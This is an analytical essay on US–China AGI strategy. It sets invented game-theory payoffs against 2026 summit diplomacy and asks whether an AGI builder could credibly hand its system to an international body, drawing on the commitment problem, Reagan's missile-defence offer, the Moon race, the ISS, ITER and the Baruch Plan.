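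Katzke and Futerman also say that any non-negligible risk of war, loss of control or upheaval at home would make both states prefer restraint. That is right for a state that wants only to survive, since mutual restraint gives it that. But suppose that Arvia would also like to dominate, and values sole control of a superintelligence at 6 and a disaster at 0. Racing alone is then worth 6 × (1 − risk), which falls below 4, the value of mutual restraint, only if the risk is greater than a third, so a government that put the risk at a quarter would still race.

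States may therefore be in different games depending on what they believe about AGI. The payoffs below are on the same invented scale.

| Belief about AGI | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Left behind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It spreads gradually, like electricity | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | Both race, and neither regrets it |
| The first builder wins and stays in control | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Both race, and both regret it |
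| The first builder will probably face an attack or lose control | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Each holds back if it trusts the other enough |
| Whoever builds it loses control, and everyone dies | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither can gain by racing |

Scher and colleagues are close to the last row. MacAskill suspects that American leaders are nearer to the first, and Katzke and Futerman made a similar observation in 2024, when the dominant view in American politics was that the country should keep a general technological lead. A government in the first row has no reason to join a race to superintelligence or to share a laboratory with its rival. If events convinced it that AGI would be decisive, it might move to the second row as easily as to the third.

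The two governments must also guess each other's beliefs. Suppose that Belmar is in the third row but thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Arvia is in the second and will certainly race. Belmar can then put the chance that Arvia will hold back at no more than 60 per cent. Belmar needs that chance to be at least 50 per cent, so it must be more than 83 per cent sure that Arvia would hold back if it were in the third row too. Arvia's leaders have the same doubts about Belmar, and know that Belmar doubts them.

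In all these games, cooperating means that nobody builds the system. Katzke and Futerman mention others' proposals for a single international project, but the treaty they defend would have states refrain from building superintelligence. Joint creation changes the payoffs because the partners also get an AGI. If sharing one is worth 6 to each country and racing alone is worth 5, cooperating is worth 6*p* and beats racing whenever *p* is above 50 per cent. This illustrates Goldstein and Salib's argument that sharing could persuade governments that would never accept a ban.

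Sharing can also make betrayal more tempting, because a partner that leaves the project takes home what its engineers have learnt. If this knowledge raises the value of racing alone to 7, racing is worth 1 + 6*p* and the prisoner's dilemma returns. The partners would also have to agree on who runs the laboratory and how to divide the benefits, which they would not need to do if both held back.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

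Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. They signed nothing on AI guardrails, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). They also agreed to create boards for trade and investment, but these seemed not to cover AI or advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

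*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials welcomed the safety talks because the talks could give the United States insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That would be just as good a reason to talk to a rival if the United States had no wish to cooperate.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. They did not discuss export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Xi visited the White House four days later. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. But Xi called for safeguards at that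 summit, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

The summit produced an agreement, which the White House announced on 25 September and China's State Council confirmed the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The two countries set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the Trump administration's name for all AI, and the Chinese text calls it the AI Dialogue. More seriously, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count, or what each side would have to tell the other.

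In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare next their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

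Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The same day, Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum that the United States would not allow anything that stifled AI. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House press pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation", while *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, from Turkey's state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, says he opposed "globalist regulation". Under the first wording, Trump might still accept light rules agreed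 with Xi, but under the second he was rejecting the kind of global authority that a handover would need and that MAGIC would create.

On 20 November, Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which is a much narrower promise. Either version would cover more decisions than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

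### How Beijing describes the talks

Chinese accounts of the talks emphasize safety more than Trump's speeches do. In Xinhua's official report on the Shenzhen meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". But the report attributes no remarks on AI to Trump and does not mention an agreement on guardrails. China's government also called the September dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

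Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai read the earlier Beijing summit in a similar way. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the leaders with helping to put AI issues on a more pragmatic footing as strategic competition over technology intensified. It presents the summit as adjusting the rivalry rather than ending it.

Chinese officials most often use the phrase "strategic stability" for their overall relationship with the United States, and Xinhua reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for it. Katzke and Futerman explain that Chinese strategists' version of this idea depends on each power remaining vulnerable to the other. An American superintelligence that could disarm China would end this mutual vulnerability, so China has a strong motive to prevent one. A joint project would do that, but so would a ban, an equally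 strong Chinese system or a credible threat of sabotage.

Beijing also wants AI to spread. Xi told the APEC leaders that AI and the digital economy are engines of growth, and urged them to use AI to upgrade their industries. China has been courting other countries with open-source AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. China would find it hard to reconcile this diplomacy with a laboratory that shared its best models only with Washington. It would have to stop giving away the weights of its most advanced models, and explain to the countries it had courted why two powers should hold a monopoly.

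### The distance to a shared project

The 2026 agreements cover talks, warnings and a principle for armed forces. They do not limit training runs, and neither government has offered to merge laboratories, share weights or let the other inspect its data centres.

The United States and China are moving away from the equal split of compute that OpenSeek would need. The most advanced chip China can buy from Nvidia under licence is the H200, which Bessent described as second-tier. He said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. He also argued that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An American official who reasons this way would think equal compute made the United States less secure.

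The incident channel is useful even if the countries go no further, since two racing powers also want to avoid an accidental war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and went on building nuclear weapons. But that August they also signed a treaty against testing them in the air, in space and under water. Small agreements sometimes lead to larger ones. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group argued for starting with farm trade because easier deals can build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Duettmann and colleagues gave the same advice about AGI.

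The progress so far also owes a lot to Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a joint laboratory would probably need to last longer. A formal treaty would need the approval of two thirds of the US Senate. An agreement between presidents would be quicker, but the next US president could abandon it, and China would take that into account when deciding what to reveal.

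### What rivals have built together

The physicist Niels Bohr failed to persuade the wartime allies to talk to the Soviet Union before the atomic bomb existed, but rivals have offered to share other ambitious technologies. On 20 September 1963, President Kennedy proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. This is the closest precedent for building AGI jointly, because the leading side made the offer in the middle of a race.

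Kennedy had raised the idea with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961. Khrushchev declined, and tied cooperation in space to progress on disarmament. His son Sergei later said that his father had also worried about showing the Americans how weak the Soviet missile force was. A Moon landing offered prestige and very little military advantage, but the rockets shared much of their technology with nuclear missiles, and engineers who worked on one could learn about the other.

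By 1963 Khrushchev was warming to the idea of a joint Moon landing, according to his son, though his government never accepted it. On 12 November, ten days before he was killed, Kennedy ordered NASA to prepare proposals for working with the Soviet Union, including on lunar landings. In December, Congress barred NASA from spending its budget on a joint crewed lunar landing with any other country without congressional consent. The offer had depended on one president, and it faced opposition at home even though nobody expected the winner of the race to the Moon to rule the world. American and Soviet spacecraft first docked in 1975, six years after the United States had won that race.

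The International Space Station went much further. In 1993 the United States invited Russia to join a station it was already planning with Europe, Canada and Japan, and 15 countries signed the final agreement in 1998. The partners have kept crews on board since November 2000. They stayed together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, partly because the station needs both Russian thrusters, which help hold it in orbit, and American solar panels, which supply most of its power. Splitting the weights, as Forethought proposes, would make the partners in an AGI project depend on each other in a similar way.

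But Russia joined the International Space Station after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when it needed money and the Americans were not afraid of losing to it. The United States wanted to save money and give Russian rocket engineers a reason not to sell their skills to countries such as Iran. The station is a laboratory, and owning it gives no state power over another. China, the rival that matters most for AGI, has never been a partner. Since 2011, American law has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special clearance, and China has built its own station.

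Rivals can share research with great economic promise. The United States and China are both members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, along with the European Union, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. Success could be worth an enormous amount, because fusion might supply plentiful energy without carbon emissions. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a joint fusion project to President Reagan in November 1985, during the Cold War.

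The members of ITER, the international fusion project, had plenty of time and little to fear. The leading nuclear powers had opened up magnetic fusion research in 1958, since magnetic fusion reactors offered no quick route to a better bomb, and commercial fusion was decades away. The members did not sign the ITER agreement until 2006, 21 years after Gorbachev proposed the project, and its managers said in 2024 that research would begin in 2034. When the United States left the project from the late 1990s until 2003, its absence was a nuisance to the other members but did not threaten their survival.

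ITER's members can also keep their national fusion programmes. They contribute mostly parts made by their own industries, and all of them have access to the results, so each can later build fusion power stations at home. The partners in a single AGI project, by contrast, would each have to agree never to build their own AGI with what they had learnt.

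## Would the builder hand AGI over?

If other countries did not expect a builder to hand its AGI over, they would have reason to interfere before the system was ready. Whether they can expect a handover depends largely on how much power the builder would have once the system was ready.

### How a project could become a government

Forethought warns that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government, assuming that the project knows how to align its AGI and that an intelligence explosion happens too fast for anyone to restrain it. The project's board, which by default could also change the AGI's rules, could then give the AGI to a global institution. It could just as freely automate more than 99 per cent of the economy for its own purposes, or seize the resources of space and keep everyone else out.

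How likely this is depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the intelligence explosion. If AI improves quickly, other countries have little time to react, and if that pace lasts, the project ends up with far more capable systems. Concentration is how far the project can get without relying on outsiders. A project that still needs foreign machines to make its chips is easier to stop than one that can build everything itself.

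MacAskill and Moorhouse expect about ten years of technological progress in each year of an explosion. At that pace, the seven-month American lead that Finke estimates would amount to about six years of progress. That is a large military advantage, but a country with the weapons of 2026 could not safely disarm a nuclear power with the weapons of 2020. This rough comparison suggests that, to disarm a nuclear rival safely, the builder would need faster progress or a lead that kept growing because its better AI did better research. Forethought claims only that nobody can yet rule out an explosion that is very fast, very long and very concentrated.

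Others disagree about the odds that a country which developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts them above 50 per cent. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite a forthcoming study that considers such an advantage unlikely, because the builder would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, writes that finishing a week early would not matter much in itself, and that a rival whose AI always stayed nearly as good would probably keep its independence.

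Other governments could also threaten war or withhold parts for chip-making until they were given the weights. Forethought expects this pressure to work less well against an alliance that includes the whole chip supply chain. MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would include most of that chain, so outsiders would find it harder to force a handover from it than from the United States alone.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

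War harms both sides, so two states that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why they sometimes can't. If one state is about to become much stronger, it can promise not to use its new strength to demand better terms, but it will have an incentive to break that promise later. The other state expects this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

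In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be invaded. Neither state has to be unusually aggressive, and they understand each other's motives perfectly.

An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to a handover. Arvia is about to build AGI, and its rival Belmar is not. Everything the two countries can divide before Arvia has AGI is worth 100, and everything after that is worth 900. If they fight, the winner takes everything from that time on. Belmar has a 50 per cent chance of winning now and a 5 per cent chance once Arvia has AGI. Fighting at either time would lower Belmar's total by 10.

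If Belmar acts now, it can expect 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490. To persuade it to wait, Arvia could give it the entire 100 beforehand and promise it a generous share of the rest. But once Arvia has AGI, Belmar could expect only 0.05 × 900 − 10 = 35 from a fight, so Arvia would not need to leave it more than that. Waiting is therefore worth at most 135 to Belmar, much less than the 490 it can expect from acting now.

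Both countries would be better off with a peaceful and equal split, which would give them 500 each. Arvia might sincerely offer one, but once Belmar could no longer enforce the deal, it would have to rely on Arvia's goodwill. For waiting to be as good as acting now, safeguards would have to leave Belmar with a chance *q* of about 44 per cent of winning after AGI (from 100 + 900*q* − 10 = 490). The safeguards would therefore have to preserve nearly all of Belmar's present strength.

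Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when a shift in power increases what one side could secure by fighting by more than the surplus. The surplus is the total to be divided minus what each side could secure by fighting now. If fighting also costs Arvia 10, it could secure 490 now and 0.95 × 900 − 10 = 845 after AGI. That is a gain of 355, while the surplus is only 1,000 − 490 − 490 = 20. Even if Belmar could claim all the savings from avoiding a later war, waiting would be worth 155 instead of 135, still less than the 490 it could secure by fighting now.

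The example is heavily simplified. It has only two countries, each acting as a single person, and both know when AGI will arrive and how much it will change the odds. Nobody loses control of the AGI. The winner of a war takes everything. Both countries care only about the average result, so Belmar is no more cautious when it risks ruin than when it risks a bad harvest.

The cost of war is probably the least realistic number. A war between nuclear powers could destroy most of what they were fighting over. If it cost Belmar more than 400, Belmar would do better to wait, even though it expected Arvia to break its word. Belmar's current odds of winning matter less, because it would still prefer to act with a 15 per cent chance and a cost of 10.

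*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives further reasons to doubt that states would start such a war. Politicians with no experience of AGI may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop it, and a government seems very unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. But if Belmar waits because it doesn't take AGI seriously, that doesn't make Arvia any more likely to hand its system over.

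Fearon uses the First World War to show both the argument's strength and its limits. German leaders were willing to risk a war in 1914 partly because they feared that Russia was growing stronger. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would have been so clearly unenforceable that it was not worth making. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

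Fearon also identifies a remedy, in which the rising state gives away some of the sources of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make gains too, so that they had less reason to attack it. Handing over AGI would apply the same remedy. But it would work only if the builder transferred the system before the balance of power had shifted far, and if other countries could confirm that the builder had kept no copy.

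### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

President Ronald Reagan offered to share with the Soviet Union the technology from the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American research programme for shooting down nuclear missiles. If it worked, the technology might have given the United States a decisive advantage by letting it strike first and then stop whatever missiles the Soviet Union had left. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev did not find Reagan's offer credible, according to the Nuclear Museum.

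They discussed it again at Reykjavik on 11 October 1986. According to the American record of that afternoon, *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan said the United States had neither the ability nor the wish to carry out such a first strike. He proposed a treaty that would commit the United States to share the benefits of missile defence as both countries eliminated their ballistic missiles. He also recalled that after the Second World War, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it had offered to put them under international control (the Baruch Plan).

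Gorbachev answered that he could not take the offer seriously. He said the United States would not even supply the Soviet Union with oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or milk factories, and that sharing its high technology would be a "second American Revolution". Reagan replied that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not receive the benefits. Gorbachev said he didn't think Reagan knew what the project contained.

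The next morning, Reagan argued that sharing would be in America's own interest, since a defence that everyone had would threaten nobody. According to the US Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Gorbachev instead wanted both countries to promise to stay for ten years in their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and the Americans to keep their research inside the laboratory. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot* reported that the talks collapsed over this demand.

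Reagan was asking Gorbachev to trust what the United States would do once it had a working defence, but Gorbachev wanted to delay its getting one. Reagan could not have kept the promise himself, because his term ended in January 1989 and the system was years away. Gorbachev said he might be unable to repeat his proposals in a year or so, and Reagan said he was in the same situation.

China could respond to an American promise to give away a finished AGI as Gorbachev responded to Reagan's 1986 offer to share missile defence. The United States will not sell China the most advanced AI chips, so the promise would sound at least as odd as Reagan's offer did.

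The comparison has limits. Gorbachev also said that the programme did not worry him militarily, although he had reason to say so even if it did. The United States never built a shield that could stop a full Soviet attack, so nobody learnt whether it would have shared one. Reagan was also offering only to share the technology, while a country that handed over AGI would give up sole control of its own system. He and Gorbachev found it easier to agree on weapons that both countries already had and could count than on one that nobody had built. In December 1987, they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, with on-site inspections.

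### Two transfers instead of one

Reagan's government owned the programme he offered to share, but companies own today's leading AI systems. A handover may therefore take two transfers, first from the company to its government and then from the government to the global institution.

Forethought thinks a company is less likely than a government to become a world government. A company's own government starts with much greater military force, can monitor the company and can take it over if it becomes too powerful. A government that has AGI is under no such authority. The easiest transfer for a state to force is from a company to itself, but it would then be harder to make the AGI's new owner give it up.

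A company might still resist handing over its AGI. Forethought expects that the AGI would by default obey either the chief executive or the company's ordinary system of governance. Even under ordinary governance, the chief executive might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, make a deal with them or ignore them. Forethought therefore wants governments to lead the first AGI project. If they don't, it expects the relevant government to step in anyway, probably in a hurry and without foreign partners.

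The owners would expect payment. Hornstein reported in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest American public pension plans stood to gain from Anthropic's rise. A government that took the company's models without paying would take money from teachers' pension funds as well as from founders and venture capitalists.

The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes for public use. It also limits who can order the taking. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Congress could authorise the seizure of an AI company, but the debate might last longer than the time between AGI and superintelligence.

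American politicians are already considering milder forms of public ownership. President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI would donate shares to a proposed public wealth fund, but Anthropic was staying out. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Sam Altman was suggesting a 5 per cent stake in each leading company, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

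A stake that small would bring in money without giving the government control of an AGI. It might also make a handover less likely. If the company gave its most valuable product to a global institution, the government's shares would lose much of their value, and the public would lose the payouts the fund had promised.

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, would take control as well, arguing that oligarchs should not own a weapon of mass destruction. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) answers that every major technological revolution produces such demands, always with the same appeals to safety, security and sharing the wealth. Both sides are arguing about the first transfer, from company to government. After nationalisation, an American government that had just paid an AGI's owners for it, or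 fought them in court, would still have to persuade voters to let foreigners share control.

A company could try to avoid this by giving the AGI directly to the institution. But its government could forbid the export of the weights, and would probably do so if it thought they were decisive. If the data centres were on its own territory, the government could also send in troops.

### What could hold the builder to its word

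*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that abandoning it would be either impossible or lead to losses. A safeguard can make it impossible for the builder to break a promise by taking away some of the builder's power, or it can give the builder a motive to keep the promise by attaching losses to breaking it. The prospect of losses may be enough for ordinary treaties, but after an intelligence explosion the builder might easily absorb losses that would deter any government today.

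A public pledge changes only the builder's motives. In the example, suppose Arvia promises Belmar half of the future after AGI, a share worth 450. If Arvia broke the promise and left Belmar 35, it would gain 415. To deter this, the damage to Arvia's reputation would have to outweigh that gain, although everything the two countries had to divide before AGI was worth only 100.

Patell and Guest doubt the damage would be anywhere near large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Other states usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the country that broke it, but a country with a decisive advantage might no longer need to deal with them.

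Reputation fails for a similar reason. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. People who expect to meet often can usually sustain cooperation by returning good for good and bad for bad. The gunslingers cannot, however often they expect to meet, because the one who is shot dead cannot retaliate. A country's long record of keeping treaties shows only how it behaves when others can retaliate.

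Patell and Guest point out that even if a rival believes the present government would share AGI, it also has to consider whether the next government would, and whether the present one might change its mind once domination was within reach.

They still think that reassurance could prevent a war, because real governments will be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States would abuse one, and may expect any such advantage to be temporary. The example supports them if the losses from war are large. Suppose that Belmar's losses from fighting are 250, so that acting now is worth 250 after subtracting them. If Belmar gets the whole 100 beforehand and a promise of half of what follows, it should wait if it thinks the chance that Arvia will keep its word is more than a third. With the original losses of 10, the chance would have to be about 86 per cent. But this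 only keeps Belmar from attacking. Arvia still has to decide whether to hand over its AGI, and it is as tempted as before to keep it.

Benefits given in advance may not help much either. In the example, Belmar already receives everything available before AGI and still prefers to act. Benefits that made Belmar stronger, such as advanced chips, chip factories or the weights of models nearly as good as Arvia's best, would help more because they would improve its odds after AGI. Forethought wants countries outside the first project to receive major benefits and credible assurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty, but it is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power over the project. China would then depend on the builder to keep providing the benefits.

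Congress could require the transfer by statute, and the Senate could approve a treaty that promised it, but Congress can repeal a statute and can override a treaty in domestic law by passing a later statute. A president who commanded an AGI might ignore the statute or the treaty. The law would matter most if it changed what other people did, for instance if it led generals, judges and engineers to refuse to help a president who was breaking it.

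Staff who refuse to cooperate would directly reduce the builder's power, as long as it still needed them. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. But the staff used their power against a board whose duty was to put the company's mission before its profits. Staff who own shares might not insist that the company give away its most valuable asset.

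Staff would also lose power as AI took over their work. An engineer the company needs to run the AGI one month might be unnecessary the next. Staff could therefore insist on a handover only early on, when fewer people would be convinced it was urgent.

The AI itself could instead refuse to help its country disempower others. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests that a superintelligence that refused would do much to counter a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest similarly consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that governs the AI's behaviour. This would limit the builder's power if the builder could not retrain the system, but under Forethought's default the board can change the rules at any time. Other countries would also need to know that the builder had trained the AI as it claimed and had no second version without the restriction.

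Rivals who can still retaliate limit the builder's power whether or not it consents. Fearon's rising state can exploit its new strength only because its rival would by then rather give in than fight. If Belmar kept nuclear-armed submarines that Arvia could not find, and Arvia believed Belmar would use them, Arvia could not impose whatever terms it liked. This would do more to protect Belmar from conquest than to secure it a share of AGI. A threat of nuclear war is believable from a country facing destruction, but much less so from one that wants a seat on a board. To enforce a handover, Belmar would need a threat it could carry out and survive, such as cutting off the supply of an essential part for Arvia's chip factories.

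A "foreclosure guarantee" is Patell and Guest's term for a step that would make it difficult or impossible for the builder to threaten other countries' survival. Splitting the model's weights among several countries or putting kill switches in the chips might provide one. Arvia would have to accept such measures before AGI made it too strong for others to insist on them. By then Belmar's engineers would need access to Arvia's data centres, and the two countries would already be sharing control of an unfinished system.

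## What happened when both routes were tried with nuclear weapons

Governments have considered both routes once before, for the atomic bomb. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged the United States and Britain to approach the Soviet Union before any of them had the weapon. In 1946, when only the United States had it, American officials offered to put the technology under an international authority. Both attempts failed, and by 1949 the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

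Bohr's plan was only a partial version of joint creation, because he wanted the allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and agree on how to control it, but not necessarily to build it together. The 1946 offer was closer to a handover, although the United States meant to keep its bombs until near the end of the process.

### Before the bomb

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and joined the British scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. Aaserud (2006), in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, writes that a briefing in London convinced Bohr that a bomb might be ready within months. Bohr thought the Soviet Union, then an ally against Germany, would lose all confidence in its partners if it first learnt of the bomb when they used it.

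Bohr later quoted his wartime memoranda in an open letter to the United Nations, *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950). In July 1944 he warned that, without an agreement on control, a "perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. He expected other countries to cooperate if all could share in the industrial benefits of atomic energy. By March 1945 he also wanted every major industrial and military enterprise open to international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of early attempts to govern nuclear weapons, observe that the 1944 memorandum left out how countries would verify an agreement, in what order they would act and what they would do with existing weapons.

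Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944, three weeks before D-Day. The president of the Royal Society had feared that Bohr's vague phrasing and "inarticulate whisper" would hurt his case, and the meeting was a disaster. Roosevelt was much warmer on 26 August and promised to raise the matter with Churchill. But Roosevelt was known for avoiding disagreement face to face, and he and Churchill rejected the idea at Hyde Park on 19 September. In their memorandum, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code name for the project, they agreed to keep the project secret and to go on working together after Japan's defeat. They also ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians", and Churchill told an adviser that Bohr ought to be confined.

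Approaching Stalin in 1944 might have had a slightly better chance of success than approaching him later because, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, he was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945. But he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country, and Bohr's plan depended on them, so the approach would probably have failed. It would still have revealed little, since Soviet spies already knew about the project.

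In June 1945, two months before Hiroshima, James Franck and six other scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made another attempt to persuade the government. *The Franck Report* (1945), addressed to the Secretary of War, argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics. The country could not corner the world's uranium either, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the Earth's land and would very probably find some. A larger stockpile would not make the country safe, because a rival that expected to lose a long contest might be tempted to strike first.

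The Franck Report estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. It proposed that the United States demonstrate the bomb to foreign representatives in a desert or on a barren island, then offer to renounce it if other countries accepted effective controls. It argued that if the United States used the bomb on Japan without warning, few countries would trust its wish to abolish the weapon.

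But if an agreement looked unlikely, they advised against even a demonstration, because it would start the race and shorten the American lead. The builder of an AGI would face the same difficulty, because it would probably have to reveal the system to negotiate a handover, and its rivals would then know for certain that they could build one too.

### An authority that would own the dangerous work

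The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. In December, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and American officials needed a plan to put before it. A committee led by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, appointed five consultants, chaired by the public official David Lilienthal. One of them, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. He taught the others the physics and drafted much of what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

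In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began by looking for a way to inspect national programmes, and unanimously concluded that inspection alone would fail. The early steps towards a power station and a bomb are much the same, so inspectors would have to work out what the owners of a plant intended. A single plant for enriching uranium would need about 300 inspectors. Good scientists would not want such dreary work, and an agency that did no research would soon fail to recognise new methods. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat itself.

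The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb. It would mine and refine the world's uranium, own and run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence. The United States would transfer its plants to the Authority, whose international staff would then develop the technology, so the plan would begin as a handover and continue as a joint project.

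International ownership would make cheating easier to detect. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the rules, whatever they meant to do with the ore. The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries. If the treaty collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their territory, none of them would be far ahead.

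The consultants placed too much hope in "denaturing" uranium and plutonium, which meant mixing in other isotopes so that countries could use the material for power but not easily for bombs. They admitted that a country with enough skill and equipment could reverse the process. Other scientists called the idea impractical, and Zaidi and Dafoe write that later experience has not supported it.

Acheson's committee forwarded the report with a letter about American security. The committee pointed out that the United States could keep making bombs after it proposed the plan, and even after the Authority opened, until a later stage that its own government would choose. It also estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

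### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and rewrote parts of it. He presented his plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, opening with a warning that the delegates had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

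Baruch's main change was to add swift and certain penalties, possibly including atomic attack, that no country could veto in the UN Security Council. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan had relied on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. He also gave private companies a larger role in mining and refining. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, without an equivalent American disclosure at that point.

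Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan to ban the bomb outright.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | An international authority owns all dangerous work | A weaker authority owns or manages the most dangerous work and licenses the rest | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up in the last stage, with no date for ending production | Given up after controls are in place | Destroyed within three months |
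| Punishment | None laid down in detail | Swift and certain, with no veto | Left to each country's own laws, with the veto intact |

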